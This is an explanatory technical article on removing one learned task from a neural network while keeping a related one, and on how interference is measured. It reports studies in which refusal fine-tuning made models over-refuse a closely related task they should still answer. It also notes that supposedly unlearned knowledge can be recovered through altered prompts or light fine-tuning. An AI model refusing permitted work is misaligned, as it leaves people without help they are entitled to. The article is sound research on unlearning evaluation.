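# Removing One Learned Task While Keeping a Closely Related One: Interference and How It Is Measured

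## What it means to remove one task and keep another

Selective removal is the attempt to make a trained neural network stop doing one thing while it keeps doing everything else as before. Developers want this when a model has learned something private or dangerous and training a new one from scratch would cost too much. The abilities that most resemble the one being removed are usually the hardest to preserve.

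Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to do two tasks with five-letter strings. One task is to copy the first letter, so the answer to *jaegm* is *j*. The other is to copy the last, so the answer to *gxlkt* is *t*. The input doesn't name the task. It contains four solved strings followed by an unsolved one, and the model has to infer the rule from the solved ones. For example, if *oebmq* is paired with *q* and *ucpiv* with *v*, the task is to copy the last letter. Once a model could do both tasks, the researchers trained it further to answer every last-letter problem with a special refusal symbol.

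Early in the further training, some of the models also refused first-letter problems, which they had solved until then, even though one in ten training examples showed a first-letter problem with its correct answer.

In this example, the developer wants to suppress or erase copying the last letter (the removed task) and leave copying the first letter (the kept task) unchanged. Interference is any unwanted change in the kept task caused by removing the other. When interference makes a model refuse requests it should answer, researchers call it over-refusal.

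### Fine-tuning, loss and gradient

A neural network computes its output from the input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training searches for parameter values that give a low loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and their loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This loss is 0.69 if the probability is one half, 4.6 if it is one in a hundred, and nearly zero if the model is almost certain of the correct token.

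The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a short way against its slope lowers the loss a little. Gradient descent repeats this over many examples, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on a model that already works, usually with fewer examples and smaller steps. In the copy experiment, the learning rate was 0.0003 while the models learned to copy and 0.00001, a thirtieth of that, while they learned to refuse.

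This procedure does not confine each task to its own parameters. A step that lowers the loss on last-letter problems changes parameters that first-letter problems may also depend on, and a gradient computed only from last-letter problems includes no term for the loss on first-letter problems.

Developers work with two sets of data. The forget set holds the examples whose effect on the model should be removed, and the retain set holds those whose effect should stay. In the strict usage of *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024), the forget set is part of the original training data and the retain set is all the rest. The terms are used more loosely for large language models, where the forget set is often a sample of text on the unwanted subject and the retain set is often general text that stands in for everything else the model knows.

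### Three aims under one name

Much of this work is called machine unlearning, a term covering aims that have little in common beyond making a model forget something.

The original aim of machine unlearning was to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still disputed. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, gives the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would like a chatbot to stop answering questions about them.

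Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, formally define unlearning as successful if the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on the training data without the forget set. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model became better at mathematics in general. Removing the influence of those solutions also means losing whatever part of that improvement a model trained without them would lack. Under this definition, a loss on a related task counts as interference only if the retrained model would not show the same loss.

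Removing a capability is different because no list of documents defines what has to go. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may not want it to help anyone make a virus more transmissible, whichever of many thousand papers the model learned this from. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removal succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls towards the 25% expected from guessing, while scores on general tests change little. The benchmark's designers wanted models to lose expert virology, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, but keep ordinary biology, and they had to decide where to draw the line between the two.

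Refusal training aims to make a model refuse certain requests, not to change what it knows. An assistant should refuse to give instructions for building a bomb but still explain the chemistry in a school textbook. Yoon and colleagues observe that the line between these is a matter of policy and cannot be determined from the training data.

Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee achieving another. In one of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains, but the new model may still produce the number because it has seen many others like it. More often, a model stops giving an answer but still contains the information needed to produce it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of image classifiers, calls it suppression when the internal representations of the unwanted class persist in the network's middle layers and are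 hidden only at the output, and deletion when they are gone from every layer.

A method designed to remove knowledge from a model may only suppress it. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) classifies methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or suppress it, and reviews evidence that many of the removal methods behave like suppression. Altered prompts can bring back the supposedly forgotten answers, and so can a little further fine-tuning, even on data that does not contain those answers.

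Yoon and colleagues would prefer to reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of data and use other names for the rest. They accept, as a reasonable compromise, that people may keep using it for everything if they add a qualifier and test for the property the qualifier names. The compromise seems more likely to prevail because the broad usage is so well established. Either way, readers have to check what an experiment aimed to do before applying its results elsewhere.

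The copy experiment by Bruijns and colleagues used refusal training. Its models learned a new response to last-letter problems, and to give it only to those problems, a model must still be able to tell them from first-letter ones. The experiment was designed to suppress the ability to copy a last letter, not erase it, so the results may not carry over to erasure. Erasure uses a different training signal, and the damage to the kept task may also differ, with wrong or garbled answers instead of refusals.

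### How the common methods work

Gradient ascent reverses training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the original answers less probable. The loss has no upper limit, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed with a simple classifier that an example keeps changing the parameters just as strongly after the model has forgotten it. Unless something counteracts it, gradient ascent soon makes a language model produce gibberish.

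Random-label methods replace the true label of each example in the forget set with one drawn at random, then train the model on the new labels with ordinary gradient descent. With language models, the substitute is often a plausible false statement. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this particularly endangers retained examples that closely resemble forgotten ones. If the model represents the two almost identically, making it confident of a wrong label for the forgotten example will pull the retained one to the same wrong label.

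Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to fix gradient ascent. It adapts methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the answers in the forget set. Let r be the probability that the model now gives such an answer, divided by the probability it gave before removal began. The NPO loss is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1. With β = 1, once the answer is a hundred times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the example barely changes the model. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

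Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's representations, which are the lists of numbers the network produces from text at a chosen layer. It trains the model to move the representations of forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, so that later layers receive nothing useful. A second term in the loss penalises any movement in the representations of retain-set text, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes. A closely related method in Li and colleagues' paper replaces the random vector with a computed direction, the difference between the model's representations of "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some hazardous subject.

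Refusal fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods. The developer replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal and trains as usual. Maini and colleagues used a hundred ways of saying "I do not know the answer", while the copy experiment used one reserved symbol. Because the loss has a definite target, training does not diverge as it does under gradient ascent. However, the loss on refusals does not penalize the model for also refusing questions outside the forget set.

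Mixing in retain data supplies some of that, and developers can combine it with any of the other methods. In the simplest version, the total loss is the forgetting loss plus a weight times the ordinary loss on retained examples. A common variant instead penalises any difference between the model's output probabilities on retained examples and the original model's. The 10% of first-letter problems in the copy experiment served as retain data.

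The choice of retain data matters a good deal when the kept task is closely related to the forgotten one, and the papers that introduced the two benchmarks differ on which text to use. Maini and colleagues expected text close in meaning to the forget set to make a good retain set. Li and colleagues had collected such text for biology and computer security, but found that their method worked better with general encyclopedia articles, since closely related text risked reteaching the model what it had just lost. As a result, their models lost introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

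### What "closely related" can mean

Two tasks can resemble each other in their inputs. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to forget Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist. "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" and "When was Donald Trump born?" have the same wording apart from the name, and removing the answer to one can disturb the answer to the other, though the two men have no connection. In the copy experiment the inputs are even more alike, because the same unsolved string can belong to either task and only the solved examples before it indicate which one applies.

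Closeness in subject matter is the more familiar kind. Petrarch and Leonardo Bruni are close to Varchi in this sense, as is anyone mentioned in the text about him. Maini and colleagues built their benchmark around this kind of distance, with questions about other invented authors nearest to the forget set, followed by questions about real authors and then general facts about the world. But *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* cites earlier work in which the questions damaged most were those that shared only their wording with the forget set, so a test that covers only neighbouring subjects may miss the worst of the damage.

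Tasks can also share steps of computation. In both copying tasks, the model must read the solved examples, infer a rule, find a position in the new string and copy what is there. The same part of the network may carry out these steps for both tasks, or separate parts may. Researchers call tasks entangled to the degree that they share representations, pathways or parameters inside the model. The degree of entanglement cannot be judged from the tasks' wording or subject.

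One way to measure how closely related two pieces of text are is to measure the distance between a model's representations of them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) did this after removing knowledge from a language model and found that the closer a retained example was to the forget set, the more the model's answer to it had deteriorated. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) compared a forget set that was similar in meaning to the retain set with one that was not, and estimated that removal was about 50% more difficult for the similar pair. This is a single comparison using the paper's own measure of difficulty, but it agrees with the first result. The distance is specific to each trained model. Bruijns and colleagues found that the representations of the two copying tasks were very close together in some networks and well apart in others, although the networks had the same architecture and differed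 only in the order in which they were trained on the tasks.

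## Scores and reference points for interference

The same fine-tuning run can show severe interference or almost none, depending on what researchers measure, when they test the model and what they compare it with. Two models are also harder to compare when one has forgotten more than the other.

### Refusals, wrong answers and loss

In the copy experiment, Bruijns and colleagues recorded two scores for the kept task. The refusal rate is the share of test problems that the model answers with the refusal symbol, and accuracy is the share it answers with the correct letter. If a model refuses 10% of first-letter problems and solves 75%, it answers the other 15% with a wrong letter, perhaps by copying the last one, and the refusal rate alone would miss those errors. In this experiment the two scores agreed, because the models that lost accuracy lost it to refusals. After an attempt at erasure,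 a model may not refuse at all, so researchers rely on accuracy or loss.

Loss reflects changes too small to alter an answer. If the probability of the correct letter drops from 0.99 to 0.55, that letter is still the model's first choice, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.60. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used loss to score six language models from which they removed knowledge of biology. The models started with different losses, so the researchers measured each one's rise from its own starting value.

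A model's loss can also fail to reflect damage that is obvious in its output. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on dialects and counted the character errors in their transcripts. Errors rose sharply and then fell, but the loss showed this only faintly.

### Peak damage and final damage

Suppose a model solves 99% of kept-task problems before fine-tuning, 60% at its worst point and 98% at the end. Its final damage is 1 percentage point and its peak damage is 39. If another model goes from 99% to 94% and stays there, its final and peak damage are both 5 points. The first model did better than the second by final damage but far worse by peak damage.

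Researchers who train networks on a series of tasks overlooked such dips for years because they usually tested only after finishing each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every training step and found that networks lost much of their accuracy on old tasks when a new one began, then partly recovered. They named this the stability gap. To score it, they took the lowest accuracy on each old task at any test since the network had learned it, and averaged over the old tasks:

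minimum accuracy = (1/(k − 1)) · Σᵢ minₙ A(Eᵢ, fₙ)

Here k is the number of tasks so far, and A(Eᵢ, fₙ) is the accuracy on old task i after training step n.

One of their experiments split 100 classes of images into 20 tasks. At the end, the network's average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9%, but its minimum accuracy was 0.5%. When the researchers tested only every thousandth step, the minimum was 3.6%, because they missed the deepest part of some dips. But because the peak is the worst of many readings, random fluctuations inflate it, and testing more often inflates it further. Peaks from two models are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same schedule.

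Mixing in old data does not necessarily prevent a temporary drop in performance on old tasks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports such a drop even when training on each new task included all the data from the earlier ones. Those networks were learning new tasks rather than having one removed, but the result suggests that retain data in a removal run may protect the final score on the retained task better than it protects scores during the run.

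Bruijns and colleagues measured interference by its peak, the highest over-refusal rate at any test during fine-tuning. In the models that showed interference, accuracy on the kept task later recovered, so a test at the end alone would have missed most of the effect. Final damage matters more to a developer who releases only the finished model, but the peak matters in practice if the developer stops training early, as many do once the model has forgotten enough. The peak can also be evidence that two tasks share mechanisms, even if further training repairs the damage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that lasting damage can also occur without any temporary collapse.

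### The retraining reference

For refusal training, the natural point of comparison is the model before removal. For data deletion, researchers add a second one, the model retrained without the forget set. This retraining reference splits the change in two:

accuracy before − accuracy after = (accuracy before − retrained accuracy) + (retrained accuracy − accuracy after)

The first bracket is the loss caused by deleting the data, and the second is the avoidable loss caused by the removal method. If accuracy on a related task was 90% before removal and 80% after, and the retrained model scores 84%, then 6 of the 10 lost points come from the deletion and 4 from the removal method. A method that left accuracy at 88% would lose only 2 points, but its score would be 4 points above the retrained model's, which suggests that the model still benefits from the deleted data.

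Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, applied this standard to a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. They deleted half of the training photographs of couches. A network retrained without them still recognised 47.4% of the deleted photographs because it had learned about couches from the other half, so a method that lowered this figure to zero would forget too much. By this standard, gradient ascent forgot too little, leaving the figure at 68.6%. It also did too much damage, cutting accuracy on the remaining couch photographs to 66.6%, compared with 99.7% in the retrained network.

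Zhao and colleagues combine such comparisons in a "tug-of-war" score, (1 − d_forget) · (1 − d_retain) · (1 − d_test). Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the model after removal and the retrained model, on the forget set, the retain set or a separate test set. A perfect match scores 1. The score is convenient for ranking methods but poorly suited to measuring interference. A model that differs from the retrained model by 10 points on only the forget set gets 0.9, the same as one that differs by 10 points on only the retain set. Because the differences are absolute, forgetting too much and forgetting too little can also give the same score.

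The result of retraining varies somewhat with the training seed. A retrained model is also the wrong reference for refusals. A network trained only on first-letter problems has never learned to refuse, so it would probably answer a last-letter problem with the first letter. Wybitul and colleagues used a model trained without the biology articles only to decide when to stop each removal run. They stopped once the run's loss on biology text rose slightly above that model's, and took any further rise as a sign of general deterioration rather than additional forgetting.

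### Comparing models at equal forgetting

Suppose that after fine-tuning, model A refuses 95% of the removed task and 10% of the kept task, while model B refuses 70% and 5%. Model A suppresses more of the removed task but does more harm to the kept one, so the models cannot be ranked from these four numbers. If model B were trained further until it also refused 95% of the removed task, it might refuse 8% of the kept task, which would be better than model A, or 25%, which would be worse. Combining the numbers into one score doesn't help, because the ranking depends on the formula. Subtracting kept-task refusals from removed-task refusals gives 85 for A and 65 for B, which favors A, but dividing removed-task refusals by kept-task refusals gives 9.5 for A and 14 for B, which favors B.

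Researchers run the removal several times on each model with different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The invented results below show the share of the removed task that each model refuses, then the share of the kept task that it refuses.

| Learning rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% / 4% | 70% / 5% |
| Medium | 85% / 6% | 85% / 11% |
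| High | 95% / 10% | 95% / 22% |
| Very high | 93% / 30% | 94% / 40% |

The very high rate is worse than the high rate on both counts, so the researchers discard it. The remaining runs form the retain–forget frontier, also called a Pareto frontier. Within each model's frontier, no run is better than another on one count without being worse on the other. When both models refuse 85% of the removed task, model A refuses 6% of the kept task and model B refuses 11%. At 95%, the figures are 10% and 22%. Model A has the better trade-off throughout this range.

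Wybitul and colleagues built their frontiers from four to six settings, with five unlearning seeds for each. They compared models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, meaning the correct next token was typically about two thirds as probable as before. A frontier is informative only if the settings vary enough, so *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) chooses a range for each method, from settings that barely change the model to settings that reach a target level of forgetting.

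Comparing methods under identical settings can be misleading. In tests on models that handle both images and text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that many untuned runs lowered performance on the forget and retain sets by about the same amount. After a separate search for each method's settings, the strongest methods lowered performance much more on the forget set than on the retain set. *I-CARE* (2026), a study of image generators, also found large differences between methods after an attempt to equalise their settings. It plotted forgetting against damage to 99 other concepts, and the runs were widely scattered, with only a handful at the edge. A frontier drawn along that edge shows what the luckiest runs achieved. Adding runs can improve the frontier but never worsen it, so a fair comparison also gives each model the same number of attempts.

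Researchers can instead hold retention equal and compare forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, did this by mixing the parameters from before and after removal:

mixed parameters = (1 − α) · parameters before + α · parameters after

They chose the largest α, between 0 and 1, that preserved a set share of the original performance on retained data, and then measured how much the mixed model had forgotten. In their opening example, gradient ascent removed more before mixing, while negative preference optimization retained more. Once they matched retention, negative preference optimization removed more. When they removed 1% of the training data from the language model Llama-2-7B, however, gradient ascent did better. Mixing takes little compute because it needs no new removal run, but it evaluates a blend that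 the removal method never produced.

*GRU* (2025) uses the same procedure with 85%, 90% and 95% of performance preserved. *RULE* (2025) summarises the trade-off by the area under a curve, at several minimum levels of retention. The choice of level matters, since some methods in that comparison scored zero at the stricter levels, and reporting several levels at least shows this.

Matching also requires a good measure of forgetting. Two models may refuse equally often even though one has erased the answers and the other only suppresses them. Wang, Han and colleagues looked for a score that would rank models in roughly the same order before and after attempts to recover the lost knowledge. They chose extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. A model that needs the first 20% of the answer has an extraction strength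 of 0.8.

The peak scores in the copy experiment may compare models that have forgotten different amounts of the removed task. Bruijns and colleagues gave all the models the same fine-tuning schedule, but one model's over-refusal could peak when it refused half of the removed task and another's when it refused nearly all of it. Their plots of both refusal rates over time partly guard against this. Plotting one rate against the other would be a stricter check.

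### Damage that averages hide

Interference often affects a small part of what a model has learned, so an average over all the retained data can hide it. In Dolgova and Stich's experiment, the remaining couch photographs made up about one in two hundred of the retained images. A 25-point drop in accuracy on these photographs alone would lower accuracy across the retained images by about an eighth of a point.

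One of the tested methods, influence unlearning, did almost exactly this. It estimates how the parameters would have differed without the deleted examples and adjusts them accordingly. Its accuracy was 99.6% on all retained photographs (99.9% for the retrained network), 74.6% on retained photographs of couches (99.7%), and 32.0% on new photographs of couches (49.6%). It ranked second of seven methods by average difference from retraining on the standard scores, but sixth on the couch scores.

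The removed class is an obvious place to look, but damage can spread to examples with other labels. Dolgova and Stich therefore also sorted examples by the cosine similarity between their representations and the average representation of the forget set. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each bin B of similar examples, they calculated

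Δ(B) = retrained accuracy on B − accuracy on B after removal

and the same difference for the average probability of the correct class, which can reveal damage before any answers change. For most methods, the gaps were largest in the bins closest to the forget set.

Narrow bins contain few examples, so their scores are noisy. On the hundred or so test photographs of couches, even the retrained network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs, so a gap of a few points there is little evidence of a real difference. Sorting by similarity also misses any kind of closeness that the similarity measure does not capture. A question that shares its wording with the forget set may be placed in a distant bin if the model represents the two differently. Wybitul and colleagues instead grouped their text by subject and reported a separate score for articles on medicine, chemistry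 and the environment. They never used these articles during removal, so the training objective did not directly protect them.

### Measuring entanglement before removal

If entanglement causes interference, measuring entanglement before removal should help predict the damage. The common measures compare the model's representations of the forget set with those of the retain set.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the entanglement score in 2024. Let φ be the representation of an example in the network's second-to-last layer, μ_R and μ_S the average representations of the retain set R and the forget set S, and μ the average over all the training data. The score is

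ES = [mean over R of ‖φ − μ_R‖² + mean over S of ‖φ − μ_S‖²] / [½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)]

where ‖ ‖ denotes length. The top is the spread within the two sets and the bottom is the separation between their averages, so a higher score means more entanglement. With one number per example, two equally large sets that each have variance 1 and average −1 and +1 score 2. If the averages move to −0.1 and +0.1, the score is 200.

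To test whether entanglement makes removal harder, Zhao and colleagues ranked training images by their distance from the overall average and took three forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. For a network trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, the sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every removal method had a lower tug-of-war score on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, and methods that assign random labels had the largest drops.

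The forget sets also differed in their average memorisation score, which measures how much more likely a network is to classify an example correctly if that example was in the training data. The average rose from 0.08 in the least entangled CIFAR-10 set to 0.39 in the most entangled. The same researchers found that memorised examples are harder for most methods to remove, so part of the apparent effect of entanglement may be due to memorisation. Memorisation can't explain the results for random-label methods, which did better on memorised examples but still did much worse on entangled ones.

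The entanglement score describes each set only by its average and spread, so it can misjudge sets with unusual shapes. If all the forget examples lie near 0 and the retain examples lie half at −5 and half at +5, the sets do not overlap, but the score is infinite because their averages are the same. The score also depends on the relative size of the sets. For the same averages and spreads, it is nearly twice as high when the sets are equally large as when the forget set is a tiny part of the data.

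Wybitul and colleagues use the variance entanglement score from Zhao and colleagues, which is the same kind of ratio. They applied it to language models by averaging the final-layer representations over each piece of text and scaling each average to length 1. The score is also insensitive to shape, and the averaging hides short biology passages in articles about something else.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points, commonly k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Then

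MMD² = mean k within R + mean k within S − 2 · mean k between R and S

This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate, so a higher value means less entanglement. With a sensible σ, it would correctly separate the sets at 0 and ±5. If σ is far too small, every point looks unlike every other, and if it is far too large, the measure reflects little beyond the averages. Wybitul and colleagues added together kernels of five widths to reduce this dependence. Zhao and colleagues used MMD to check their own score, and both measures put the forget sets in the same order. But on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the entanglement score quadrupled from the lowest set to the highest while MMD² fell by less than 0.1%, possibly because σ was poorly chosen. Agreement on the order is therefore weak evidence about the size of the differences.

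The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to become the other. Doing this directly is difficult when each point has hundreds of coordinates, so the method projects all the points onto a random line, sorts each set along it and pairs them in order. For two sets of n points and L lines,

SW² = (1/L) · Σ_l (1/n) · Σᵢ (r_l,i − s_l,i)²

where r_l,i and s_l,i are the i-th smallest projections of the two sets on line l. Wybitul and colleagues used 512 lines. A higher value again means less entanglement. The measure needs no σ, but it dilutes a difference confined to one direction. In a representation with 1,024 coordinates, as in their models, a random line captures on average only 1/1,024 of the squared distance between two sets that differ by a simple shift.

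These measures have no common scale, so Wybitul and colleagues reported each one's change relative to an ordinarily trained model. All of them, like the cosine similarity between task directions that Bruijns and colleagues used for the copy tasks, describe representations at a chosen layer but don't identify the parameters that produced them. Two subjects can be far apart in the final layer even when earlier layers process them with the same parameters, so a removal method that changes those parameters can damage both.

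## How many trained models a comparison needs

An interference score describes one network after one removal run. A second network trained on the same data with the same settings but a new seed starts from different random parameters and sees its examples in a different order, so the same removal method may do more or less damage to it. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) applied 18 removal methods to image classifiers trained from ten seeds and found that a method's results could change with the seed even when its settings and the data stayed the same.

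The differences can be large. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) trained face-recognition networks from ten seeds and removed a few photographs from each. With random labels, accuracy on those photographs averaged 49 percentage points below that of retrained networks, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Some of this spread has little to do with training, because the forget set changed with every seed and held at most 18 photographs, so one photograph moved the score by more than 5 points. Removal was also run only once on each network, so the results cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the run.

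The same four researchers separated the two in a larger experiment. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from 75 seeds and ran each removal method ten times on every network, with a new unlearning seed each time. They used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which sorts the same photographs into 20 broader categories. In some tests they removed a whole class, and in others a narrow class within a broader one.

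### Splitting the variance

Let Z be the score after a removal run, and let m(s) be the average score over all possible removal runs on the network with training seed s. Then

Z = m(s) + [Z − m(s)]

The first term depends only on the network. The second averages zero for every network, so the two terms are uncorrelated and their variances add:

Var(Z) = σ²_train + σ²_unlearn

Here σ²_train is the variance of m(s) across networks, and σ²_unlearn is the variance between removal runs on the same network, averaged over networks. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the network's share of the total:

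ICC = σ²_train / (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) equals the correlation between the scores of two removal runs on the same network. If the ICC is 1, repeating the removal on a network gives the same score every time. If it is 0, another run on the same network is as informative as a run on a new network.

Now take the average over I networks with J removal runs each. Averaging the J runs on one network divides σ²_unlearn by J but leaves σ²_train as it was. Averaging over I independent networks then divides both by I:

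Var(mean) = σ²_train / I + σ²_unlearn / (I · J)

Suppose the training variance is 9 and the unlearning variance is 3, so the ICC is 0.75. With ten removal runs on one network, the variance of the mean result is 9 + 3/10 = 9.3. With one run on each of ten networks, it is 9/10 + 3/10 = 1.2. More runs on the single network would still leave the variance above 9, while one run on each of two networks lowers it to 6.

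Using a single network also makes the average look more certain than it is. The network's ten scores differ only because of the removal runs, so their variance will be around 3. A researcher who treats the scores as independent will calculate the standard error of the average as √(3/10), or 0.55, when the true figure is √9.3, or 3.05. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval calculated this way will contain the true average only about three times in ten.

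### How much the network matters for different methods

The table gives the variances, in squared percentage points, for removing a narrow class. Forget accuracy is accuracy on test photographs of the removed class, and retain accuracy is accuracy on test photographs of all the other classes. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. UNSIR damages the network with artificial noise and then repairs it on retained data. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate the original model on retained data and a randomly initialised one on the forget set.

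| Method | Forget: training variance | Forget: unlearning variance | Forget: ICC | Retain: training variance | Retain: unlearning variance | Retain: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 22.7 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| SSD, deterministic | 295.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Bad Teacher | 7.6 | 12.0 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
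| Random labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

All the entries are averages over five removed classes, so an ICC need not equal the ratio of the variances beside it.

For random labels, most of the variance in forget accuracy comes from the removal run, as expected for a method that draws its labels at random. A comparison that uses a single trained network still has a variance of at least 7.2 (a standard deviation of 2.7 points). Retain accuracy hardly varies under random labels or Bad Teacher, but it is averaged over every remaining class, which could hide variation in the damage to the class nearest the forgotten one.

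The original SSD software averages gradients over a batch before squaring them, so its result depends on how the unlearning seed shuffles the batches. The deterministic version differs only in squaring each example's gradient before averaging. This removes all the variance between runs and most of the variance in retain accuracy, but the variance in forget accuracy rises to 295, a standard deviation of 17 points. The researchers had not retuned the method for the new calculation. Forget accuracy probably varied less under the original version because that version pushed it close to zero in nearly every network, where it had little room to vary, while the untuned version did so only in some.

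The training variance also depends on which class is removed. For deterministic SSD, it averaged 295 across the five classes, with a standard deviation of 199. Training more networks doesn't address this, because they could all be tested on the same unusually easy or difficult forget set. Cadet and colleagues found a similar effect for single photographs, using an attack that predicts from a network's loss whether a photograph was in its training data. On networks trained without the forget set, the attack still labelled the same 10% of the forget set's photographs as training data for all ten seeds, compared with the 0.1% expected from coin flips.

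The four researchers also ran smaller tests outside image classification. In one, ten simulated clients jointly trained a model to rank search results, and the removal step had to undo the influence of malicious clients. Ten removal runs from one trained model varied much less than single runs from ten models. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, from five seeds on the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then ran removal once on each model to erase some of those authors. With gradient ascent, the scores for both forgetting and retained ability spanned almost the whole range. This is weaker evidence about training seeds, because one removal run per model can't separate variance due to training from variance due to removal. The forgetting score was also a p-value, and p-values spread widely between 0 and 1 even when there is no real difference to detect.

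Starting from a single trained model can also bias a score. The 2023 NeurIPS competition on unlearning judged entries by comparing the outputs of many models after removal with those of many retrained models. To save computing, the organisers ran each entry 512 times from one trained model. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) repeated the evaluation with many trained models and found that the single-model setup had underrated the entry that added the least randomness of its own, probably because its runs from one model were too alike to match the variety among retrained models. Training 1,024 original models once and reusing them for every repetition gave much the same scores and ranking as training new ones each time, so reuse is a reasonable way to save computing if there are enough models to begin with.

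### Choosing the number of seeds

A 95% confidence interval based on the normal distribution extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. If W is the full width the researcher wants, the number of networks needed is

I = 4 · 1.96² · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / W²

If the variance is 9 between networks and 3 between removal runs on the same network, estimating an average to within 1 point either way (W = 2) takes 47 networks with one removal run each. Ten runs per network reduce this to 36 networks, and additional runs cannot reduce it below 35.

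The best J depends on what training and removal cost. If training one network costs c_train and one removal run costs c_unlearn, including the time to compute the scores, the total cost for a given precision is lowest near

J = √[(c_train / c_unlearn) · (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train)]

In the image experiment, training a network took about 990 seconds, and a random-label run with scoring took about 200. With the variances in the table, J, the number of runs per network, comes to about 5. An interval 2 points wide for forget accuracy then requires about 61 networks and 34 hours of computing, compared with about 195 networks and 64 hours at one run per network. For a deterministic method, J is always 1.

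Comparing two curricula takes more models than estimating one average, because the variances of the two averages add. If each curriculum has a total variance of 12 and each model has one removal run, an interval 2 points wide for the difference requires 93 models per curriculum.

The formula treats the variances as known, which is unrealistic for a new experiment. For random labels and retain accuracy, it gives a single network with four removal runs if W = 1. But the researchers had already estimated the variances from 75 networks, and the training variance can't be estimated from one. Suppose a pilot with ten networks gives a total variance of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from about 5.7 to 40, so the number of networks needed for W = 2 could be anything from 22 to 154. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for small samples, and should be 2.26 for ten networks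 and 4.30 for three.

Even these corrections assume that scores are roughly normally distributed. This assumption fails for accuracies near 0% or 100%, and for scores that are usually good but occasionally collapse. If one network in twenty loses the kept task entirely, a pilot of ten networks has a 60% chance of including no such failure, and the formula will then give far too small a number of networks.

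### What counts as a replicate

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can independently assign to a treatment. When researchers compare curricula, the treatment is the order of the training data, which applies to a whole training run, so the unit is the trained model. Testing the same model on more strings measures it more precisely, and repeating the removal fine-tuning shows how much the result varies between removal runs, but neither increases the number of units.

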